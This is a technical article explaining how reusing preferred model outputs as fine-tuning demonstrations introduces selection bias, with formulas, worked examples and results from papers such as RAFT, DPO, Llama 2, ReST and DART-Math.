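# Selection bias when preferred model outputs are reused as demonstrations

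## How preferred outputs become demonstrations

Selection bias is the error that arises when the way items are chosen for a sample is tied to what the sample is meant to measure. For example, a survey of restaurants that are still open overstates how well new restaurants do. A version of this problem occurs when developers train large language models on preferred outputs. A model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model picks the better one. The chosen answer is the *winner*, and a rejected answer is a *loser*. Developers then use the winner as a *demonstration*, an example of what the model should do, and train a model to imitate it as if an expert had written it.

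The word "demonstration" used to have a narrower meaning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, demonstrations were answers that hired labelers wrote by hand, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then compared outputs of the resulting models and marked the ones they preferred. OpenAI trained a scoring model on these comparisons and used its scores to improve the language model by reinforcement learning. Demonstrations and comparisons were separate datasets with different uses. Reusing preferred outputs as demonstrations moves text from the comparison dataset into the demonstration dataset.

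### One prompt through the pipeline

An example from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, a public collection of comparisons between chatbot answers, shows the steps. A user asks how to get a girlfriend to cook more. The chatbot suggests reminding her how nice the food tastes, and the user replies that they could do that more. The *generator*, the model that writes the candidates, then produces two continuations. One recommends telling her how much the user enjoys her cooking and pointing out the work that goes into a great meal. The other reads, in full, "Have you considered making an effort to create more harmonious interactions?" The *rater*, the person or model that judges which output is better, chooses the cooking advice.

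In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) use this pair to illustrate the dataset. Before their main experiment, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, for one pass on the preferred answers from the dataset's 112,000 training comparisons. This step turned answers like the cooking advice into demonstrations, although that advice had only needed to be better than a near non sequitur.

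They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a prompt x and a demonstration y, SFT lowers the loss −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to y given x. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so this loss is a sum over all the tokens in the demonstration, and training raises the probability of the whole demonstration. The loss doesn't include the rejected output or the rater's reason for the choice.

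Developers collect comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, counts this among the core intuitions for why such data works so well. The more usual destination for a comparison is a *reward model*, a model that gives each output a score. Its training normally rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how raters choose:

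P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers, which are unobserved scores of how good each answer is, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. If they differ by 1, the worse answer still wins about 27% of the time. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing −log σ(r_w − r_l) over the recorded pairs, where w marks the winner and l the loser.

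A finished reward model has several uses. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers and the reward model scores them. Training, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more probable, while a penalty limits drift from the starting model. In *best-of-n* sampling, as *GRAM* (2025) describes it, the reward model picks the best of n candidates. *Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* adds a training step in which developers run SFT on the outputs that scored highest or passed a filter.

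Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, with the loss

−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where π_ref is a frozen reference model and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to it. The update raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. If both answers open with the same sentence, that sentence's contributions cancel. Under SFT on the winner alone, the model learns the sentence.

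### From top-rated samples to a "new gold standard"

In 2022, OpenAI was already selling models trained on selected model outputs. According to its model index, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces in part, text-davinci-002 was trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI called this method FeedME. Outsiders had widely assumed that the model was trained with reinforcement learning, and a LessWrong post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, corrected this. Its author had earlier blamed reinforcement learning for the model's habit of repeating the same few answers. Jan Leike of OpenAI, when asked which models had written the top-rated samples, said they were "a mix of previously trained models". The older models might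 therefore have had this habit already, and fine-tuning might have copied it. Nobody outside OpenAI could test this because the training data was private.

RAFT replaced the human rating with a reward model. For each prompt, Dong and colleagues sampled K answers and kept the one with the highest reward. They fine-tuned the model on the selected answers, then repeated the process with the improved model. Their reward model agreed with human choices on about 75% of validation comparisons.

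Rafailov and colleagues tested the simplest version, which they called Preferred-FT, as a baseline for DPO. They ran SFT on the winners of pairwise comparisons and discarded the losers. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO won about 61% of comparisons against reference summaries and PPO won 57%. Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on the SFT model it started from. This is one experiment on a small model, GPT-J, but the result is easy to explain. The comparisons used samples from a similarly trained model, so each winner was the better of two outputs from a model about as good as the one being trained. If output quality is normally distributed, the better of two outputs is on average only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, even with a perfect rater, compared with about 2.5 for the best of 100.

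Even so, Rafailov and colleagues use winners as demonstrations when they lack a suitable reference model for DPO. The reference model should resemble the source of the pairs, and where that source is unavailable, as with HH-RLHF, they build a substitute by SFT on the winners. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that better winners consistently improved DPO's results, while changing the quality of the losers made little difference. It also showed that DPO essentially reduces to SFT on the winners in a simplified setting where the winners stay fixed and the current model keeps producing fresh losers.

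Meta used this practice in a major release, *Llama 2* (2023). For each prompt, its developers sampled K answers, scored them with a reward model, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer, which they treated as "the new gold standard". This was their only method of training on preferences until the fourth of five successive versions, after which they also ran PPO on the fine-tuned model. They sampled answers only from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the ones selected.

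A month later Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, selected outputs by a score threshold instead of comparing them with each other. Their model generated many translations of each sentence, a reward model scored them, and SFT used only those above a cutoff. The cutoff rose from step to step, as high as 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a German-to-English benchmark, the average reward, rescaled to run up to 100, was 70.9 for ordinary supervised training. It reached 77.8 after one round of generation with four filtering steps, and 83.1 after a second round with three more. Reinforcement learning with about as much data as a single round reached 71.6. The same reward model did the filtering and supplied these scores, which favors ReST, but human raters also judged ReST's translations better than the supervised baseline's. SFT on the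 filtered translations also beat the more complex losses that Gulcehre and colleagues tried.

### Current use and its appeal

*Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes ReST as commonly used in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, and model reports from 2026 support this. Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for robots and other physical agents, describes sampling four chains of reasoning per question from a model trained with reinforcement learning. The developers required a correct answer, had a language model grade the reasoning, and favored questions on which the retained chains agreed, which left about a million examples. Because further training of the reinforced model would have carried over its narrow range of outputs, the team trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model instead, though still on examples that the reinforced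 model had generated.

*Marathoner* (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 on long computing tasks in three agent programs, then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model from another company, on the 40,820 attempts that passed every unit test. *RubricHub* (2026) has several models answer each query, scores the answers with a rubric, and adds the highest-scoring answer to the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set if its score clears a minimum.

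Selecting outputs for SFT is attractive partly because it takes fewer computing resources than reinforcement learning. PPO typically keeps four models in memory at once (the one in training, a reference, a reward model and a "critic" that predicts rewards), whereas Dong and colleagues could load one at a time. The Tencent team turned to selection because it found reinforcement learning a resource-intensive way to scale reasoning. SFT is also more stable and has fewer settings to tune, and separating generation from training lets developers inspect the data before training. The result is an ordinary file of prompts and answers that mixes freely with human-written examples and can be used to train any model, including one that had no part in the comparisons. Training doesn't require the rejected answers or scores, so the file doesn't record what each answer beat or by how much.

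### Three kinds of selection

"Rejection sampling" can refer to different selection rules, not all of which guarantee that the selected text is correct. *B-STaR* (2024) defines rejection-sampling fine-tuning as training on sampled responses with the correct answer. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines it as training on whichever of m candidates a selection function scores highest. It also describes SFT data as a corpus of "correct demonstrations", but the highest-scoring candidate is guaranteed to have a correct answer only if the function checks correctness and at least one candidate passes. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) meets the stricter *B-STaR* definition because the model generates solutions to mathematics and coding problems, a binary reward marks each as right or wrong, and fine-tuning uses those marked right.

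| Selection rule | What it establishes about the kept output | If every candidate is bad | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | A rater preferred it to one other output | One still gets in | Preferred-FT in Rafailov and colleagues |
| Highest score of n | It scored above n − 1 other outputs | One still gets in | *Llama 2* |
| Correctness check | It passed a fixed test | None gets in, unless the test is faulty | *Marathoner* |

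FeedME, ReST and *RubricHub* keep only outputs that reach a minimum score. As with a correctness check, this can leave a prompt with no demonstration. But even a 7 out of 7 is a judgement, and a poor answer can pass if the labeler is lenient or the reward model is flawed.

Developers also combine the rules. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a report on an agent for weather questions, an attempt must first get full marks for correctness from an automatic checker. The developers then keep at most two attempts per question as demonstrations, preferring fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. Dong and colleagues consider it a strength that RAFT selects by rank and ignores the absolute reward, since the scale of the scores then does not matter. However, this means RAFT treats the best response from a bad batch the same way in training as the best from a good one.

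### What the word "demonstration" adds

Calling a winner a demonstration assumes three things that a comparison does not establish. The first is that the winner is good in absolute terms, as an expert's answer would be. The rater's choice shows at most that it was better than the answers it was compared with. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any global sense, and that sometimes every candidate is wrong. A reward model can still learn from such a pair, because the order may be right even when both answers are poor. SFT trains on the winner alone, so it cannot use the order. Where a sound correctness check exists, it removes much of this problem, but no such check exists for personal advice, such as advice about a girlfriend's cooking.

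The output must also have won because it was better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, worse answers regularly win, and a reward model that disagrees with people on a quarter of comparisons will prefer some of them. Checks on the final answer can make a similar error, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. The method in *Don't lie to your friends* guards against such lucky guesses by first finding sequences of actions that reliably earn good rewards, then choosing the best attempt that follows one of them. The Tencent team's preference for questions whose answers agree serves the same purpose.

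Reusing a preferred output as a demonstration also assumes that the features that didn't affect the rater's choice are worth copying. A rater may choose an answer for one fact in its second paragraph, but SFT will also raise the probability of its greeting, bullet points, hedges and closing offer of help. If both candidates came from the same model, they are likely to share such features, and the rater could not reject a shared feature by choosing the other answer.

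## What a set of winners is a sample of

Winners are a sample of a generator's outputs, reweighted by a rater's choices, whereas expert demonstrations are a sample of an expert's writing. The reweighting has a simple formula when both answers to a prompt come from the same generator.

Fix a prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the generator writes output y. The generator writes two answers independently, and the rater picks one. The *average win probability* of an output, a(y), is the chance that it beats a random output of the same generator on the same prompt:

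a(y) = E[P(y beats y′)], with y′ drawn from p

An output can become the winner in two ways. It can be the first answer and win, which has probability p(y)a(y), or it can be the second answer and win, which has the same probability if order doesn't sway the rater. The sum is the *winner distribution*:

p_w(y) = 2 p(y) a(y)

These probabilities add up to 1 because a(y) averages one half over the generator's outputs, as two randomly drawn outputs are equally likely to win when compared with each other. SFT with unlimited data and a flexible enough model reproduces the distribution of its demonstrations, so ideal SFT on winners would also produce p_w. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, derive this target and use it to work out how much such training can achieve.

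Losers follow the matching formula p_l(y) = 2 p(y)(1 − a(y)), and the average of p_w and p_l is p. The comparisons split the generator's outputs into equal numbers of winners and losers without adding new text, so the distribution changes only because developers discard the losers.

Since a(y) is at most 1, an output can be at most twice as likely among winners as it is among the generator's outputs. This is because an output must be in a pair to win it, and the two draws give it only two chances to appear. An output that the generator never produces can't be among the winners, even if the rater would have preferred it.

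The same limits apply to any feature of an answer. Suppose a doctor would always ask about kidney disease before recommending a painkiller, so all of the doctor's own demonstrations would include the question, but only 1% of the generator's answers include it. Even if the rater always prefers an answer with the question, only 1.99% of the winners will have it, because 98.01% of pairs contain no such answer. Winners can match an expert's distribution only if the expert is never more than twice as likely as the generator to write any given output and the rater's choices happen to give the outputs the right weights.

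The limit still holds when the two answers come from different generators. Each output is then at most twice as likely among the winners as in an even mixture of the two models' outputs. Drawing more candidates loosens the limit. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) show in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that when a rater picks one of K outputs, selection multiplies each output's probability by a factor between 0 and K. Users of the image generator Midjourney make this kind of selection when they choose one of four pictures to enlarge. Repeating the process can multiply an output's probability again in each round.

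More candidates don't guarantee the best output. Ferbach and colleagues assume a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model, extended to K options. As K grows, the distribution of chosen outputs approaches p(y)exp(r(y)), rescaled to add up to 1, where r(y) is the reward, so the rater still sometimes picks a mediocre output even with unlimited candidates. If a reward model always picks the top-scoring output instead, the choices keep moving toward the highest-scoring outputs as the number of candidates n grows, but slowly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports that the Kullback-Leibler divergence of best-of-n from the generator, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at most log(n) − (n−1)/n. That is 0.19 for the better of two and 3.6 for the best of a hundred. Earlier papers treated this formula as the exact value, but later proofs showed that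 it is an upper bound.

### A generator with three grades of answer

Suppose a generator writes good answers 20% of the time, fair ones 50% and bad ones 30%, and a perfect rater always picks the answer with the better grade, flipping a coin when the grades are equal. A good answer is compared with a fair or bad one 80% of the time and always wins, and it wins half of the remaining 20%, when the other answer is also good. Its average win probability is therefore 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The average is 0.55 for fair answers and 0.15 for bad ones.

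| Grade | Generator | Winners, perfect rater | Losers, perfect rater | Winners, rater right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 36% | 4% | 28% |
| Fair | 50% | 55% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Bad | 30% | 9% | 51% | 19.5% |

Even a perfect rater picks a bad winner in 9% of pairs, because both answers in those pairs are bad. A rater who picks the better-graded answer only 75% of the time adds another 10.5 percentage points of bad winners, from pairs in which the other answer was good or fair.

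If a rater picks the better grade with probability q, the distance of each grade's average win probability from one half is multiplied by 2q − 1. At 75% accuracy this factor is 0.5, so each grade's share shifts half as far as it would under a perfect rater. Good answers rise from 20% to 28% instead of 36%.

If an expert wrote only good answers, the developer's file would contain no fair or bad demonstrations. The perfect rater's file is clearly better than the generator's raw output, but 55% of it is only fair, because half of what the generator writes is fair.

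### How much one round can gain

The *win rate* of a model against another is the share of comparisons that its outputs win. A tie counts as half a win, a convention that Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, also use. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a model trained ideally on winners has this win rate against the generator:

win rate = 0.5 + 2 Var[a(y)]

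The variance is over the generator's outputs for one prompt. With many prompts, the formula uses the average variance across prompts. The proof for one prompt starts from the win rate, which is the average of a(y) over the winner distribution. Since p_w = 2pa, this equals 2E[a(y)²], with the expectation taken over the generator's outputs. The mean of a(y) is one half, so E[a(y)²] is the variance plus one quarter, and the win rate is one half plus twice the variance.

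The theorem implies that a generator gains nothing from selection if all its answers seem equally good to the rater. Selection can bring improvement when answers vary, which is why Zhang and Ranganath recommend collecting comparisons between more diverse outputs. In the three-grade example, the perfect rater's average win probabilities have a variance of 0.07, so the trained model wins 64% of comparisons with the generator.

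The formula gives the win rate as judged by the same rater who picked the winners. With the 75% rater, that rate is 53.5%. If a perfect judge compares the same two models, the trained one wins 57% of the time, because the judge adds no errors at the evaluation stage. Gains this small are consistent with the result of Rafailov and colleagues, whose Preferred-FT model did not improve significantly on its starting point.

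Zhang and Ranganath show that the win rate must stay below 100% if the generator can write at least three different outputs, and note that their formula agrees with a known result for the better of two outputs when the rater is consistent. They don't state a general upper limit, but one can be derived. If three outputs are drawn from the generator and the rater judges each pair once, independently, then E[a(y)²] is the chance that the first output wins both of its comparisons. At most one of the three can win both, and all three have the same chance, so that chance is at most one third. The win rate is twice E[a(y)²], so it can't exceed two thirds.

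This limit holds for any rater, even one with inconsistent preferences, and it still holds if someone else judges the trained model. In that case, the win rate is 2E[a(y)b(y)], where b(y) is the average win probability of y under the second judge. The product a·b is at most the average of a² and b², each of which has an expectation of at most one third, so the win rate is at most two thirds.

A perfect rater reaches two thirds when no two outputs tie. The example reaches only 64% because some of its outputs do. When three outputs share a grade, each comparison is a coin flip, and a quarter of the time no output beats both of the others. For example, the first may beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. Such cycles occur in 4% of all triples, and two thirds of the remaining 96% is 64%.

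Larger batches raise the maximum win rate of the best output against a fresh one. With a perfect rater and no ties, a fresh output beats the best of n only if it is the best of all n + 1, so the win rate is n/(n + 1), or 80% for the best of four. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a suitable n is an optimal way to get a high win rate from a limited number of samples, provided that the reward model usually orders typical outputs correctly. If n is too large, best-of-n starts to pick outputs that score well because of the reward model's mistakes.

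Developers can also discard some winners. Zhang and Ranganath extend their theorem to any filter. Let f(y) be the chance that the filter keeps output y, averaged over the rivals it might meet and the rater's decisions. For each prompt, the win rate after ideal SFT is

win rate = 0.5 + Cov[f(y), a(y)] / E[f(y)]

The covariance measures how closely the filter's choices track the rater's preferences, and the denominator measures how much the filter keeps. If the filter keeps every winner, then f(y) = a(y), which has a mean of one half, and the result is the first theorem again. A stricter filter can give a higher win rate. In the example, a check that passes only good answers keeps a fifth of the outputs and gives a win rate of 90%. The filter can make an output at most 1/E[f(y)] times as likely, which is five times here, and it can't add outputs that the generator never writes.

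### Expected and observed win rates

Zhang and Ranganath compared these predictions with results from trained models. Their generator was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model that they first fine-tuned on all the preferred and rejected answers in a preference dataset. They trained a second model as a judge and relabeled the pairs with its verdicts. Because they then knew the preference probabilities, they could calculate the win rate that each training method should reach if it worked perfectly. They then trained models with SFT on winners, DPO, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here means training a reward model and then running PPO. The same judge scored the results on 100 test prompts.

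On the OpenAssistant dataset, SFT performed about as well as the theory predicts. So did DPO with a strong penalty for drifting from the reference model, but with a weak penalty it fell short. RLHF fell well short, with win rates between 58% and 67% across four penalty settings. The weakest penalty gave 62%, although in theory weakening the penalty lets RLHF concentrate on the highest-reward outputs, with no two-thirds limit. Replacing the learned reward model with the judge made the results worse, so errors in the reward model did not explain the shortfall.

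Zhang and Ranganath blame optimization because, across their reinforcement learning runs, a lower training loss went with a higher test win rate, while choices that should have improved the ideal model made no consistent difference. They conclude that RLHF has the best target but is the hardest to train, while SFT has the worst target but is the easiest to train. This helps explain why developers keep using winners as demonstrations, even though doing so limits how good the model can become.

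The experiment is good evidence that the formula describes real SFT, at least for a small model. It is weaker evidence about quality, because the judge that chose the winners also graded the models. The judge agreed with the original preference labels only 69% of the time, and Zhang and Ranganath deliberately sharpened its preferences. With 100 test prompts, small differences between methods could also be due to chance.

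### Ties and small margins

Often some prompts are more likely than others to yield a winner, so the mix of prompts in the training file differs from the original mix. So far, every prompt has produced one winner, which kept the two mixes the same. If prompt x makes up a share d(x) of the original set and yields a demonstration with probability k(x), its share of the training file is proportional to d(x)k(x). Selection therefore reweights the prompts much as it reweights the answers.

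Ties are a common reason to drop a prompt. *TODO* (2024) counts them in several preference datasets. UltraFeedback contains 383,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, and 17.0% of them have identical scores. In a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots, 29.4% of the comparisons are ties.

If raters can't declare a tie, tied pairs stay in the data, but their labels may mean little. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that raters then pick at random, and shows that a reward model trained on these choices misjudges how strongly people prefer one answer to another. A winner picked at random from a tied pair is, on average, no better as an SFT demonstration than the loser.

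Developers who can identify ties usually discard them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Llama 3, whose developers used only pairs with a clearly better answer for DPO. Alibaba's Qwen2 team sampled several answers and paired the most preferred with the least preferred.

To test whether this helps, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs made DPO's translations worse, and a similar test on summaries gave the same result. The ties also kept the trained model closer to the reference model, because the ideal DPO model gives two equally good answers the same relative probability as the reference does.

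The ties did not cause this harm when Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry model with one that has a separate probability for ties. One version, from Rao and Kupper (1967), assumes that a judge declares a tie when the difference is too small to notice. The probability of a win becomes σ(r₁ − r₂ − α), where α is the smallest noticeable difference.

These experiments tested DPO, which learns from the difference between two answers, so a pair of equally excellent answers teaches it little. For SFT, either of those answers would be a fine demonstration. Dropping all ties discards such answers along with pairs of equally bad ones, which are not worth copying.

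In the three-grade example, a perfect rater who drops every pair with equal grades removes 38% of the pairs. The remaining winners are 52% good and 48% fair, with no bad answers, and the win rate rises from 64% to 73%. This exceeds two thirds because the developer is now filtering the winners as well as choosing them. But the calculation assumes that every prompt has the same spread of answers. If the generator always gives good answers to one prompt and bad answers to another, neither prompt will produce a decisive pair, and both will be missing from the file.

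A minimum margin has a similar effect, since it favors prompts on which the generator's answers differ widely. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a related effect in comparisons of whole models. In Chatbot Arena, ties were more common between models closer in quality, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the estimated margin. The median tie rate among the closest pairs was 21.1%. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side reduced the estimated margins at the low end, so dropping ties had made close models look easier to tell apart. These figures describe models, not prompts, but a developer who estimates the benefit of selection only on decisive pairs could overestimate it for the same reason. Zhang and Ranganath's formula averages the variance over all prompts, including those on which it is close to zero.

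### Hard prompts with no passing answer

A correctness check removes mostly hard prompts. Suppose a generator solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 5%. If developers sample each equally often and keep every correct answer, the easy problem supplies 18 times as many demonstrations on average. With four attempts at each, the hard problem has an 81% chance of supplying none.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in MetaMathQA, a public set of synthetic solutions to mathematics problems. It examined the part that GPT-3.5 generated from the training problems of MATH, a set of competition questions with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Level 5 is the largest group in MATH, but 51.1% of its problems had no correct synthetic answer, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the retained answers. The bias was weaker on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems,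 because models solve most of those.

Other projects lose prompts in the same way:

- *LightReasoner* (2025) sampled one solution to each GSM8K training problem and kept the correct ones. This left between 4,000 and 7,000 problems, depending on the model, so a weaker generator also produced a narrower set of prompts.
- *Aryabhata* (2025), on a model for India's JEE engineering entrance exam, sampled four solutions per question. For 31,470 questions none was correct, and the developers used these only for reinforcement learning.
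- *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the DeepMath problem set. The model almost always solved about 40% of problems and nearly always failed on about 18%.

The Qwen model kept reaching nearly the same wrong answer on some of the problems it usually failed. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* interprets this as a systematic misunderstanding. If no attempt at a problem passes, SFT on correct answers has no example to correct the misunderstanding, and the training file leaves out the problems on which the model most needs an expert.

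Tong and colleagues tested whether the missing problems matter. They generated all their data with DeepSeekMath-7B-RL and compared three sets of about 590,000 examples. For the baseline, they sampled every problem equally often. For Uniform, they kept sampling until each problem had 40 correct answers. For Prop2Diff, they aimed for more answers to harder problems, up to 192 each, measuring difficulty by how often the generator failed. They capped the number of attempts for both Uniform and Prop2Diff.

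| Model trained | Baseline | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The figures are average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks. Since the generator and dataset size were the same, the gains come from the changed mix of problems and answers. The gains were large for the two smaller general-purpose models and about one point for the other two. Tong and colleagues suspect that these stronger models already knew most of what they could learn from the training problems. Prop2Diff also lowered accuracy on the easy GSM8K benchmark by 0.6 to 1.4 points for all four models.

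When Tong and colleagues added one correct answer for every problem to the baseline, results on MATH barely improved. On GSM8K, where the problems are easier, guaranteeing one answer to each raised accuracy by about 8 points when the dataset was small. Hard problems apparently need many demonstrations, and collecting them takes a lot of computing. The project drew about 150 million samples, which took the equivalent of about 160 days on a single A100 GPU. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) allocates attempts more selectively, giving every problem two tries, the unsolved ones ten more and those still unsolved a hundred more. Extra attempts also make it more likely that a lucky guess will pass.

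If developers repeatedly sample every problem equally and retrain on the results, the imbalance can grow. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) found that solutions to difficult problems almost disappeared over repeated rounds.

Some developers remove hard prompts on purpose. *SlimSearcher* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to search the web efficiently, using only queries that it solved in some of four attempts but not all. This was meant to exclude trivial and impossible queries, but four attempts can't reliably identify an impossible query. If the agent solves a query 10% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing all four attempts.

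If developers keep the winner of every pair, pairwise choice retains prompts the model can't answer well, but with bad demonstrations. A correctness check removes those prompts, even though an expert could have supplied good answers to them. Statisticians often correct uneven samples by giving more weight to items that had a low chance of selection. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) does this for comparisons that consumers rarely get to make. Such weighting can restore the balance between easy and hard prompts in the file, but it can't bring back a prompt with no demonstration.

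## Relative quality and absolute quality

A rater who compares two answers to the same prompt shows which is better, but not how good either is. In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt therefore leaves those chances unchanged, and even unlimited comparisons can't reveal the constant. Each prompt has its own constant, so the winner on one prompt can be worse than the loser on another.

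Suppose the two answers to prompt A have true rewards of 3 and 2, and the two answers to prompt B have true rewards of −1 and −2. On both prompts the better answer wins 73% of the time, so the comparisons look identical. A developer who runs SFT on the winners uses the answer worth −1 as a demonstration and throws away the answer worth 2.

A reward model's scores may not be comparable across prompts. Pairwise training only compares answers to the same prompt, so the data doesn't correct a model that scores all the answers to one prompt too high. A developer who discards winners below a fixed score is relying on the model to generalize sensibly across prompts.

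DPO needs only the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected answers. It treats β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] as an answer's reward, which differs from the full reward by a term β log Z(x). Pan and colleagues explain that Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when DPO subtracts the rejected answer's reward from the preferred answer's. SFT on the preferred answer involves no subtraction, so it trains the model to imitate that answer whatever its absolute quality.

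### When both answers are wrong

Both answers in a preference pair are often wrong. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built seven sets of pairs from mathematics and search questions, treating the answer from the larger of two related models as the winner. Checking the final answers could separate winner from loser in only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs, and in most pairs both answers were wrong. SFT on the winner of such a pair teaches the model a wrong answer, even if that answer contains fewer errors than the losing one.

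Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested whether DPO can learn from these pairs. They sampled answers to 3,500 mathematics problems from Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model, and trained the larger Nemotron-8B on them. Training it to prefer correct answers to wrong ones raised its accuracy in mathematics from about 71.1% to 73.0%, and training it to prefer one wrong answer to another raised it to 71.9%. Training it to prefer wrong answers to correct ones also improved its accuracy over the untrained model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But some of the gain may come from DPO training on mathematics in general, whichever answer the pairs favor, so the 0.8-point gain is weak evidence that pairs of wrong answers teach a useful preference.

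Raters could report that both answers are bad. Chatbot Arena offers voters this option separately from an ordinary tie, which distinguishes two poor answers from two equally excellent ones.

It can also supply the missing constant. Economists who model shopping add an *outside option*, buying nothing, and set its value to zero. As a proposal, raters could likewise choose between the first answer, the second answer and neither, with a reward of zero for neither. If the Bradley-Terry model extends to three options,

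P(first) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + 1)

P(neither) = 1 / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + 1)

and r₁ is the logarithm of P(first) / P(neither). On prompt A, raters would pick the better answer 70.5% of the time, the other answer 26% and neither 3.5%. On prompt B, the figures would be 24.5%, 9% and 66.5%. The better answer beats the other by the same odds on both prompts, but the third option shows that prompt B has no answer worth copying.

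This works only if "neither" means the same thing on every prompt. If raters accept a rough answer to a hard question but reject an equally rough answer to an easy one, their standard varies by prompt, and the unknown constant remains. For SFT, a better outside option might be an answer from the model that the developer is about to train, because training on a winner worse than that answer is likely to make the model worse.

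### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that preference pairs can improve a model even when neither answer is better than what the model already writes, as long as there is a quality gap, or delta, between the two. Yao and colleagues had earlier reported a similar result. Models they trained to prefer less wrong answers over more wrong ones improved at knowledge puzzles and writing biographies.

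Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, and trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before this training, 56.1 after SFT on the winners, and 64.5 after DPO on the same pairs. The 3B model's average fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and rose to 59.0 with DPO. The 8B model's largest reported loss from SFT was on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges answers to open-ended requests. Its score there fell from 24.9 to 8.9.

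A second experiment used an objective measure of quality, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
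| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, with 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings lowered the number of headings the model produced, while DPO that preferred the same answers to ones with two headings raised it to 81.1. Reversing the pairs lowered the count, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it, so preferring the answer with more headings caused the increase. The model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading, which is a success by the chosen measure but not an answer anyone would want. The pairs showed that more headings were better but not how many were enough. The same gap in the data leaves the constant for each prompt undetermined.

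For a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, then trained it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family. The preferred answers were therefore exactly as good as what the model already produced. DPO raised the average score from 63.9 to 64.3, SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. These differences are small, but they are in the directions the hypothesis predicts.

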